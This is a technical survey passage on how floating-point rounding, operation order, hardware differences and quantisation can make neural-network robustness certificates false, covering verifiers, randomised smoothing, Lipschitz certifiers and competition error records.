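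Exact methods can also round outward, if the solver and every calculation that prepares its input do so. Jia and Rinard considered outward rounding more practical than exact arithmetic, though in 2020 nobody had tried it with exact methods on neural networks. They also warned that a proof made this way holds only for the arithmetic it models. Switching to a Winograd routine or to bfloat16 can invalidate the proof, so they wanted developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations the results cover.

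### Exact arithmetic

A verifier can avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, but these tend to gain digits with every multiplication. Jia and Rinard doubted that exact integer-programming solvers would be fast enough for neural networks. The verifier would also have to derive the constraints exactly, which no existing tool did.

Exact arithmetic is more feasible for simpler certificates. Murray studied a method that bounds how fast a network's margin can change. If the margin can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, the network is robust within distance r wherever its margin is greater than L · r. The hard part is computing L, which depends on how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. A formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues computed L in exact fractions, but Murray describes this approach as prohibitively slow for larger networks.

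Murray's replacement uses double precision, keeps a running bound on the rounding error, and is proven never to underestimate the stretch. It runs orders of magnitude faster than the exact version. Once L is known, certifying an input takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and Murray certified a full test set of 500,000 physics records. Allowing for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the models. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but extra measurements made before deployment recovered most of it.

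A computer has checked Murray's theory in the proof language Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. Murray also found that Tobler and colleagues' program, which computes exactly, issued false certificates because the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

### Proofs that another program can check

A solver does not have to be reliable if it produces a proof that a simpler program can check. Suppose it has to show that three constraints cannot all hold: h₁ ≥ 1.2, h₂ ≤ 1.1 and h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0. The first two together give h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.1, which contradicts the third. The proof certificate contains the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them together, in this case 1, 1 and 1.

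The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results in exact fractions, and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. The solver's rounding while it looked for the multipliers doesn't matter, because the checker rejects any list of multipliers that doesn't produce a contradiction. A verifier that splits the problem into branches needs one list per branch, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case. The certificate grows with the number of branches, which can be very large for a hard property.

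Proof checking protects against ordinary bugs in the solver as well as rounding errors. It can miss mistakes in translating the network into constraints, because the checker confirms only that the constraints contradict each other. Support is still limited, and Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that each proof-producing method works with one particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a long-term goal for the competition. In 2026 its leading entrant, α,β-CROWN, reported 1,982 properties as proved, and the rules did not require a checkable proof for any of them.

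### Modelling every bit

A verifier can also represent each floating-point operation as a logic circuit on individual bits, then use a logic solver to check whether any pattern of input bits violates the property. The circuits include rounding, so the result applies to the program's actual operations, provided that the program performs them in the same order as the circuits. This approach can catch faults like the one Manino and colleagues found in SoftSign.

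Multiplying two 24-bit significands in such a circuit takes 576 one-bit products before any addition, so a layer with a million weights needs more than half a billion of them. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that researchers had not yet applied precise floating-point analysis to calculations with millions of operations, and even a modest image classifier needs that many.

Changing the network can be easier than modelling its rounding. If the weights and the values passed between layers are small whole numbers, or multiples of a fixed step, every sum is exact and the order of operations does not matter. Binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, are the extreme case. Jia and Rinard point to sound and complete verifiers for them, but proofs remain hard to get for networks of a useful size. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 robustness properties of binarised traffic-sign classifiers with about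 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. The competing tools found counterexamples to 36 and proved none.

### Wrong answers in the verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and its records are the main public evidence of how often they are wrong. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the organisers counted a tool's answer as wrong if every other tool disagreed with it, while acknowledging that it might be right. In later contests, a tool that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input that the organisers can run.

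This rule exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set involving vision transformers, a kind of image classifier. No competitor could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues responded with a benchmark, SoundnessBench. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, so the training also made the planted ones hard to find this way. The verifier then has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports for those problems must be false. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles with known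 answers into networks, 50 with a counterexample and 50 without.

Both benchmarks were part of the 2026 contest. Its main track had 3,373 problems and 13 tools, and eight of the tools gave incorrect results:

| Verifier | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
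| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of these 1,135 errors were numerical and how many were ordinary bugs. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them on any benchmark. That bug probably explains nearly all of Agate's 955 errors. The 1,135 errors also include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, and the counterexample errors cannot produce a false certificate.

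The cause of the other 180 is less clear, but some may come from a new rule about tolerances. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to obey its limits exactly, even if only rounding had pushed it outside. If the input was valid and the network's output came within 10^−4 of violating the property, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

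The contest is poorly suited to finding the errors that Jia and Rinard studied. The organisers check counterexamples with one version of one program on a CPU, so a violation that appears only with a GPU routine does not count. Most of the networks were also not designed to exploit rounding. The low number of known numerical errors is therefore weak evidence of how a verifier would handle a network from an adversary.

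A verifier can also be unsound without any recorded errors. SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling, and its developer states that its "verified" answers are unsound. The contest still counted 204 of them as correct because nobody produced a valid counterexample. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, so guessing raised the expected score of any tool that was right more than about 94% of the time.

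The vision transformers that misled everyone in 2023 were used again in 2026. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its perfect score doesn't show whether its proofs are valid. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

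## Checking a certified radius

Some certifiers return a certified radius for an input x instead of a yes or no. The radius certifies that the prediction is stable around x, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong nearby.

### The exact radius of a linear classifier

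A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w · x + b and answers according to its sign. Moving the input by δ changes the score by w · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ||w|| · ||δ||, where ||v|| is the length of a vector v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The sign cannot flip until the change reaches |w · x + b|, so every input closer than

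R = |w · x + b| / ||w||

gets the same class. Moving straight towards the boundary, along the direction of w, produces the largest possible change, so the boundary is at distance R exactly. No larger radius would be true, which leaves no room for rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and let w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1). The score is 2 and ||w|| is √2, so the exact radius is √2, or about 1.4142. The computer rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 2 by it and rounds the result to 1.42. This computed certificate is false, because the input x′ = (−0.001, −0.001) is only about 1.4156 away from x but has a score of −0.002, which puts it in the other class.

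Rounding can also make a distance look too small. A program that measures the distance from x to x′ rounds each difference of 1.001 to 1.00 and gets 1.41, which is less than the true distance. A certified radius of 1.41 would be correct, but the program would report that x′ violates it.

### Violations for unaltered images

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for violations under two threat models. In the weak model, an ordinary numerical library computes the distance, so an apparent violation can come from a radius that is too large, a computed distance that is too small, or both. The strong model uses a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance, so a violation means that an input with a different class lies within the certified radius.

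| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success rate, weak model | Success rate, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for 45 pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% | No test |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, positive hidden-layer weights | Integer programming | 60.76% | No test |
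| Network with 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | Integer programming | 15.83% | No test |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% in the weak model because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. For the digit classifiers, most of the weak-model violations disappear once the distance is measured properly. The strong-model rates correspond to about 15 images in roughly 90,000 tests.

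Jin and colleagues found violations for unaltered test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had found them only for images they had darkened. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an input that the network classified differently from the image, then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance, so the 15.83% is not the share of ordinary certificates that are false. A benchmark that uses one fixed distance will contain few such borderline cases, but a service that reports the largest radius it can certify for each input will routinely produce them.

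In practice, the violations barely help an adversary. One image of a digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, and the violating image had a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. The gap is about 10^−13, and an adversary who could change the image by 333.6 could almost certainly change it by that much more.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix, as Jia and Rinard had warned. In one example with very large inputs and very small weights, the radius was above 10^16 and its error reached about 1,000. The relative error was tiny, but a margin of 0.1 would not have covered the absolute error.

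Interval arithmetic fixes this by rounding outward at every step of the radius calculation. The program then reports the lower end of the final interval. In the three-digit example, ||w|| lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the radius lies between 1.40 and 1.42, and the program certifies 1.40. When Jin and colleagues did this for random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to zero in both threat models. They left applying the method to other verifiers for later work.

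The theorem guarantees that the reported radius is no larger than the exact one. It does not cover rounding errors that occur when the classifier runs on a nearby input, so those errors need a separate bound.

### Certifying by a noisy vote

Unlike the linear formula, which uses the classifier's weights, randomised smoothing uses only the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, so it works with any base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction.

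Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the leading class. With two classes, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ^−1(p),

where Φ^−1(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian value falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. Moving x moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. For a given p, the leading class loses votes fastest if a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates the two classes. That boundary is σ · Φ^−1(p) away from x, so x has to move that far before the vote is tied. With any other base classifier, x would have to move at least as far.

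When there are more than two classes, *Position* (2025) gives the radius as (σ/2) · (Φ^−1(p₁) − Φ^−1(p₂)), where p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the leading class's probability and p₂ is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's.

A program needs such bounds because it can only estimate the probabilities from a sample. It typically uses 100,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance that the bound for the leading class is too high. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. A batch of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten false ones by chance alone. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) contrasts this use of "certification" with the one in formal verification, where it means a proof that software performs exactly as intended.

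### Noisy copies that do not overlap

The argument about the flat boundary implicitly assumes that the same noisy copies could have come from either x or a nearby input x′. A vote at x is informative about x′ only if this is true. It is always true over the real numbers, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that it fails when a computer adds the noise, because the starting value affects which floating-point results are possible. The same is true of noisy answers in differential privacy.

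The overlap can still be large for a single pixel. Voráček and Hein looked for pairs of pixel values at most 2/255 apart whose noisy results overlapped as little as possible. With σ = 1, they found that for all but the darkest values, at least 1% of the noisy results from one value were impossible from the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them have this 1% chance of ruling out the neighbouring image, the probability that a noisy copy could have come from either image is at most 0.99^1536, or about two in ten million. The chance that even one of 100,000 noisy copies could have come from the neighbour is then about 2%.

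A base classifier can therefore treat noisy copies of x and x′ differently, even when the two images look identical. Voráček and Hein demonstrated this with a classifier that takes a single number and tests, approximately, whether it could be the result of adding noise to 210/255. With σ = 0.5, essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 passed the test, and smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 (the standard confidence bound, which is tighter than the one they used, gives 1.9). But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 passed, so 0 belongs to the other class even though it is 0.82 away, within the certified radius.

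The same idea also works for images. One classifier sorted CIFAR-10 images into two broad classes. It classified all of the first 1,000 test images correctly, each with a certified radius of 3. Yet every one of those images had an input within distance 1 that the classifier put in the other class. Ordinary network layers can carry out the underlying test, so the list of layers need not look suspicious.

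These certificates are wrong by a wide margin, unlike the linear ones, which were typically wrong in the last few digits. Smoothing makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so a tiny rounding difference can decide the whole vote. Voráček and Hein worry that a company that knows which test images a regulator will use could combine such a classifier with a normal network. The product would show false robustness on the test set and behave normally elsewhere.

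### Drawing the noisy image directly

Bounding the effect of each rounding error on the base classifier does not work for deep networks. Voráček and Hein estimate that the usual bound on how much such a network can magnify a change is between 10^30 and 10^130, so even an error of 10^−8 could in theory change the answer. Rounding the noisy image coarsely before classifying it works better. But for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 14% of noisy copies would still have a value so close to a rounding boundary that an error could matter. Coarse rounding also would not fix the faults in the Gaussian sampler.

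Their repair uses the fact that image pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. It makes rounding part of the base classifier, which now sees each noisy pixel as a whole number within a fixed range. Each of these whole numbers has a probability that follows from the Gaussian curve, so the program can draw the noisy pixel directly:

1. Compute the boundaries between the possible whole numbers in high-precision arithmetic and store them in a table.
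2. Draw a uniformly random 64-bit integer and look up the matching amount of noise.
3. Add this whole number to the pixel and limit the result to the permitted range.

This involves no floating-point addition, and the results have the same distribution as exact Gaussian noise followed by rounding, so the original theorem applies to the new smoothed classifier. Because the table has finite precision, a value can be wrong, but the chance of any wrong value in 100,000 ImageNet-sized noisy images is less than four in a million. The program can also detect a doubtful draw and count it as a vote against the certificate.

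For the number 210/255, the corrected procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the other class being 0.82 away. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the correction hardly changed the results. With σ = 0.25, for example, the network was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 60.0% of images, compared with 60.2% for the standard procedure. Across all the noise levels and radii compared, the two procedures never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images out of 500.

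| Seconds per image | Standard | Corrected, noise reused | Corrected, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (100,000 copies) | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet (10,000 copies) | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

The corrected procedure adds almost no computation if the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Each certificate still has a 0.1% failure probability, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could invalidate many certificates. This matters to an assessor who wants to know how likely it is that many certificates fail at once.

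Inputs that are not whole numbers, such as sensor readings, need an extra step. The program can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded input, and reduce the radius by the distance between the original and rounded inputs. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, the reduction is at most about 0.03.

### Are ordinary smoothed classifiers affected?

The evidence that rounding breaks smoothing certificates for ordinary classifiers is weak. Jin and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 21.11% against a smoothed network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They noted that the test seemed to compare simple majority votes, with no confidence bound on the vote at the altered image. The test also tried many altered images for each original, so some votes would go the wrong way by chance.

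The published figures fit that explanation. The 21.11% success rate was measured with noise seven times as large as the full range of a pixel and only 100 noisy copies per vote. With 10,000 copies the rate fell to 4.79%, and with a more common noise level of σ = 1 it was 0.05%, or one image. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance but would not remove a rounding fault. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability that smoothing already allows.

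Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between sound and unsound certificates for the trained networks they tested. This is reassuring for networks from a developer with no motive to cheat, because ordinary training is unlikely to make a network depend on the last digits of noisy pixels. The result does not prove that any particular certificate is true, and it does not apply to a network designed to pass an audit. The corrected procedure adds little computation for images, so an assessor can reasonably insist on it.

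### Limiting how fast a network can change

The method that Murray studied, which limits how fast a network's margin can change, extends the linear formula to neural networks without any sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Brau and colleagues give the radius for a network with this property as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

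The √2 accounts for the highest score falling while the second-highest rises. If L bounds the change in the margin itself, the √2 is not needed, and for a linear classifier L is ||w||.

For the usual ReLU network, multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives a valid L. Underestimating any factor makes the radius too large for every input. Some training methods aim to keep every factor at or below 1, but Brau and colleagues note that methods that only penalise larger values meet this limit approximately. An assessor therefore still needs a proven bound for the finished network.

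The common way to estimate a stretch factor is the power method, which applies the layer's weights repeatedly to a random vector and measures how much the vector grows. No vector can grow by more than the largest factor, so in exact arithmetic the estimate approaches the true value from below. Gram iteration instead multiplies the weight matrix by its own transpose, repeats this with the result, and takes roots at the end. Its estimate approaches the true value from above. For a layer that multiplies one input by 3 and leaves another unchanged, the true factor is 3:

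| Repetitions | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that an earlier research certifier relied on the power method and had three faults in its code. One made L far too small for networks with small weights in a layer. On a network built to exploit this fault, the certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust within distance 1.58, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A second fault made the certifier accept any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the distance. The third, the only one caused by floating-point arithmetic, reduced L to zero for networks with tiny weights.

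Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. For a digit classifier, it certified 95.74% of test images at distance 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% that the earlier certifier achieved on the same network. It supports only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms (biases). The specification describes the network in exact arithmetic, which they acknowledge leaves some floating-point problems open.

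### From the exact network to the running one

Murray examined that remaining gap. A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the true radius, but this slack does not always absorb the rounding in the running network. The false certificates that Murray found for the verified program include 30 for each of three networks in each of three number formats:

| Number format | Distances at which certificates were false |
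|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits, 11 significant binary digits) | About 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| Single precision | About 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| Double precision | About 10^−16 to 5 · 10^−15 |

These distances are far too small to matter to most users. At the distances people normally certify for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), a search among ordinary images with whole-number pixels found no violations in single precision. Voráček and Hein had predicted that rounding errors in such networks would probably be very small, because the networks hardly magnify them.

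The prediction fails if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray gave the networks large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, much as 2^53 does in 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. On the digit network, this magnified the rounding errors about a million times but left L unchanged and reduced accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, and 24 of those certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

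Increasing L cannot solve this problem, because the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close together they are. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. The certifier accepts a distance r only if, for every rival class,

computed margin at x − L · r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

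E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every input within distance r of x. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting L · r as well gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any input within r, and subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the margin that the running network computes there. If the computed margin is 0.50, L · r is 0.30, and the two errors are at most 0.05 and 0.06, the network's computed margin stays at or above 0.09 and the certificate holds. The certifier must also show that no calculation for an input within r produces a number too large for the format to store.

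The new certifier computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of products in each sum. The certifier rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing at the normal distances on the networks with adversarial constants.

In double precision, the allowance for rounding cost no certificates on any of the networks tested. In single precision, the cost varied:

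| Test images or records certified | Exact network | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (physics records) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

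The extra measurements come from running the same network in double precision. They replace some worst-case estimates of the rounding error and of the size of the values with measurements that are much smaller.

CIFAR-10 lost the most because its inputs are large compared with the distance to certify. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which was about 207 times the certified distance for CIFAR-10 and only 35 times for the 62-class character network. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference.

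The method certified nothing in half precision. Its error bounds become useless when the number of products in a sum approaches 2^11, and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products. bfloat16 is likely to do worse because it has only 8 significant binary digits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make sound certificates possible in 16-bit formats.

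## Checking that the deployed network is the one that was verified

A verifier can correctly prove that a network has a property in exact arithmetic, even though the deployed network lacks it. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves is true of the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if every property it proves is true of the outputs the network produces in its deployment environment, which includes the hardware, libraries, number format, batch size and order of operations.

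In their notation, f(x) is the exact network's output for an input x, and r(x, E) is what the same network produces in environment E. If the order of operations can vary from run to run, r(x, E) is the set of all possible outputs. To certify robustness in theory, the verifier must show that every margin in f(x) stays positive for all inputs in the region. To certify it in practice, the verifier must show this for every member of r(x, E), so the certificate is false if even one possible order of operations produces a margin that isn't positive.

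A verifier that uses exact arithmetic still proves a property of f. The proof would apply to the deployed network only if that network also computed exactly, and almost no deployed networks do.

### Bounds depend on the order of operations

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is the usual way to make a verifier theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues studied what it guarantees in the simplest case, a program that adds up a fixed list of numbers. Every layer of a neural network contains such sums, so any failure found there can also occur in networks.

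They proved that the interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. It also contains the deployed program's result if the verifier adds in the same order as the program, with the same number format and rounding rule. Without that match, the program's result may fall outside the interval. For some sums, a program that may add in any order can return a result that the verifier's interval doesn't contain.

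Three terms in double precision are enough to show this:

| Order of operations | Interval with outward rounding | Result on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 | [1, 1] | 1 |
| (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 | [0, 2] | 0 |

Adding in the first order requires no rounding, so a verifier that used it would prove that the sum is exactly 1. That is correct for real numbers, but a machine that adds in the second order returns 0. A verifier that also used the second order would round 2^53 + 1 outward to the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and its final interval, [0, 2], would contain both the exact answer and the machine's.

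A verifier could cover every order of addition by finding the one that gives the smallest result and computing its lower bound in that order, but no simple rule finds it. Szász and colleagues showed that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest can miss it, as can sorting them by absolute value. They suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, as other researchers have proved for the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

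More advanced methods have the same weakness. Verifiers that propagate linear bounds use interval arithmetic when they add constants. Verifiers based on zonotopes, which track uncertainty that several neurons share, produce somewhat wider intervals, but these can still miss a possible result.

### Networks altered to behave differently in deployment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of an MNIST digit classifier, each meant to classify normally in some environments and give wrong answers in others. Two respond to the number format and three to the order of operations. Where an alteration took effect, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

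They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, using two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux, a library for the Julia language), two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. One of the networks had these accuracies:

| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

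In three of the four columns, changing only the batch size switched the network from one behaviour to the other. An assessor who tested it with PyTorch on a GPU in batches of ten would have found nothing wrong, but a product that classified one image at a time on the same GPU would have been wrong almost every time.

The researchers then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images.

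| What the alteration responds to | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easiest to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder to detect | 6 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 |

All ten configurations therefore missed at least two alterations. The one they all detected also makes the network misbehave in exact arithmetic, so a verifier needed only theoretical soundness to reject it. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck. Those verifiers may have used wider intervals, or an order of operations that happened to cover the bad result.

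The number-format test gave each configuration a network that misbehaves in a format the verifier was not using. This mismatch is realistic, because nine of the ten configurations used double precision and most networks run in single precision or less. One can object that verification in double precision guarantees nothing about single precision, but if a certificate does not name a format, people can easily apply it to whichever one they deploy.

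The experiment cannot show how often an unaltered network loses a verified property, because the researchers sabotaged these networks and knew which features of an environment to exploit. The hardest alteration also took effect in none of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject that network anyway, since nobody can easily list the orders that a complex system might use. Their argument is convincing for a certificate meant to hold on any machine, but accepting the network could be correct if the certificate covers only one machine with a known, fixed order.

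### How much honest networks vary

Ordinary networks also give different outputs on different machines, though usually by very little. Schlögl, Hofer andBöhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, describe a clothing classifier run on three processors. Two Intel machines labelled an image "Shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD machine gave the same label with confidence 0.98742346. For another input, found by a deliberate search, the Intel machines gave the label "Shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, and the AMD machine gave "Coat" with confidence 0.49999996.

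Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations. The same model and input produced up to 26 different outputs. On the 64 configurations without a GPU, results differed between machines but never between runs on the same machine. The main cause was the width of the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once and so determine how the program splits up a sum. The number of cores also mattered, because with 16 or more, each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions. Most of the Intel processors then produced the same output.

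GPU outputs varied more. Each of the 11 GPU configurations gave outputs that no other configuration produced, and 39 of 99 GPU tests gave different outputs when repeated. Before the first input, the software timed several algorithms once each for every convolution and kept the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change the choice. In 33 runs of one model on one GPU, the software chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs.

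These differences rarely changed the label of a natural image, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal them. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large but matters when it changes the leading class. A certificate may likewise fail on a different machine unless its verified margin is far above the possible rounding error.

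An adversary can look for inputs for which a model's top two labels score almost equally. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) studies the libraries that carry out matrix multiplication for PyTorch and TensorFlow. It presents inputs that the same model labels differently with Intel's library than with Nvidia's. Moving a certified model to another supplier's hardware can therefore change its answers even though the model file is identical.

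Some differences between platforms are too large to be rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models that ran successfully on several companies' hardware. Outputs differed from the baseline for 0.2% of models on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend chips and 14.1% on Macs. The causes included inconsistent handling of special values such as "not a number", variation in the timing of instructions, and a faulty operation, which a proof that allows for rounding would not cover.

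### Answers that change between runs

Reordering a sum can change a classifier's answer even when the machine, model and input stay the same. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) studies operations in which a GPU adds results as they arrive, so the order depends on timing. Whether the effect occurs depends on which operations a network uses, and Schlögl and colleagues had not found it in their image classifiers.

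The first test used a linear classifier and an input exactly on the boundary between two classes, so the score should have been zero. In double precision, the score varied within about ±3 · 10^−9 across the orders of operations tested, but within only about ±0.9 · 10^−9 in 1,000 runs on a GPU. Repeated runs therefore revealed less than a third of the possible range, and some wrong answers appeared only about once in a thousand runs. For inputs far enough from the boundary, no order changed the answer.

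Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. The standard software for these networks adds up information from linked items in no fixed order. With unaltered inputs, one type of network classified an average of 405 of 500 items correctly, and the most harmful order found by a search reduced this to 402. The effect was larger when an adversary had already altered the inputs. In one such case, the average fell from 340 to 321. They conclude that ordinary robustness tests can overstate accuracy under attack by up to 4.6%.

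That figure comes from a real GPU that was also running a second program, chosen to bring out wrong answers. The researchers counted an item as misclassified only if at least 75% of the repeated runs got it wrong. The averages of 402 and 321 are worst-case estimates, because the search that produced them allowed any order. The results varied among the 100 trained networks by almost as much as the largest drops. On a real GPU, the order did change when other programs were running and when the GPU was divided among several users, but limiting the GPU's power had little effect. The deployment environment on a rented cloud machine can therefore depend on what other customers are doing.

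### Properties lost in quantisation

Quantisation changes a network much more than reordering does. It converts the weights and the values passed between layers to short whole numbers so that the network runs faster and uses less memory. With F binary digits after the point, the program stores each weight as a whole number of units of 2^−F. It adds up the products in each layer, then drops any digits beyond the first F after the point. Phones and other small devices commonly run quantised networks.

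In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that a property which holds in a coarse number format can fail in a finer one. For example, 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. A network that gives the right answer only if this number is above 0.3 would be right with one digit, wrong with two and right again with three.

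A constructed network of seven neurons behaves the same way. Near one input, it is robust with one or three digits after the point but not with two. Near another input, it is robust only with two. A proof about the exact network, or about a version with more digits, therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the version a company ships.

Giacobbe and colleagues also found this effect in a digit classifier with 890 neurons, when they compared a verifier for real-number networks with a method that models the quantised arithmetic exactly. The real-number verifier was sometimes wrong about the quantised network, and more often with fewer bits. The classifier also needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its ordinary accuracy suggested, so testing accuracy after quantisation is a poor way to check that a robustness certificate still holds.

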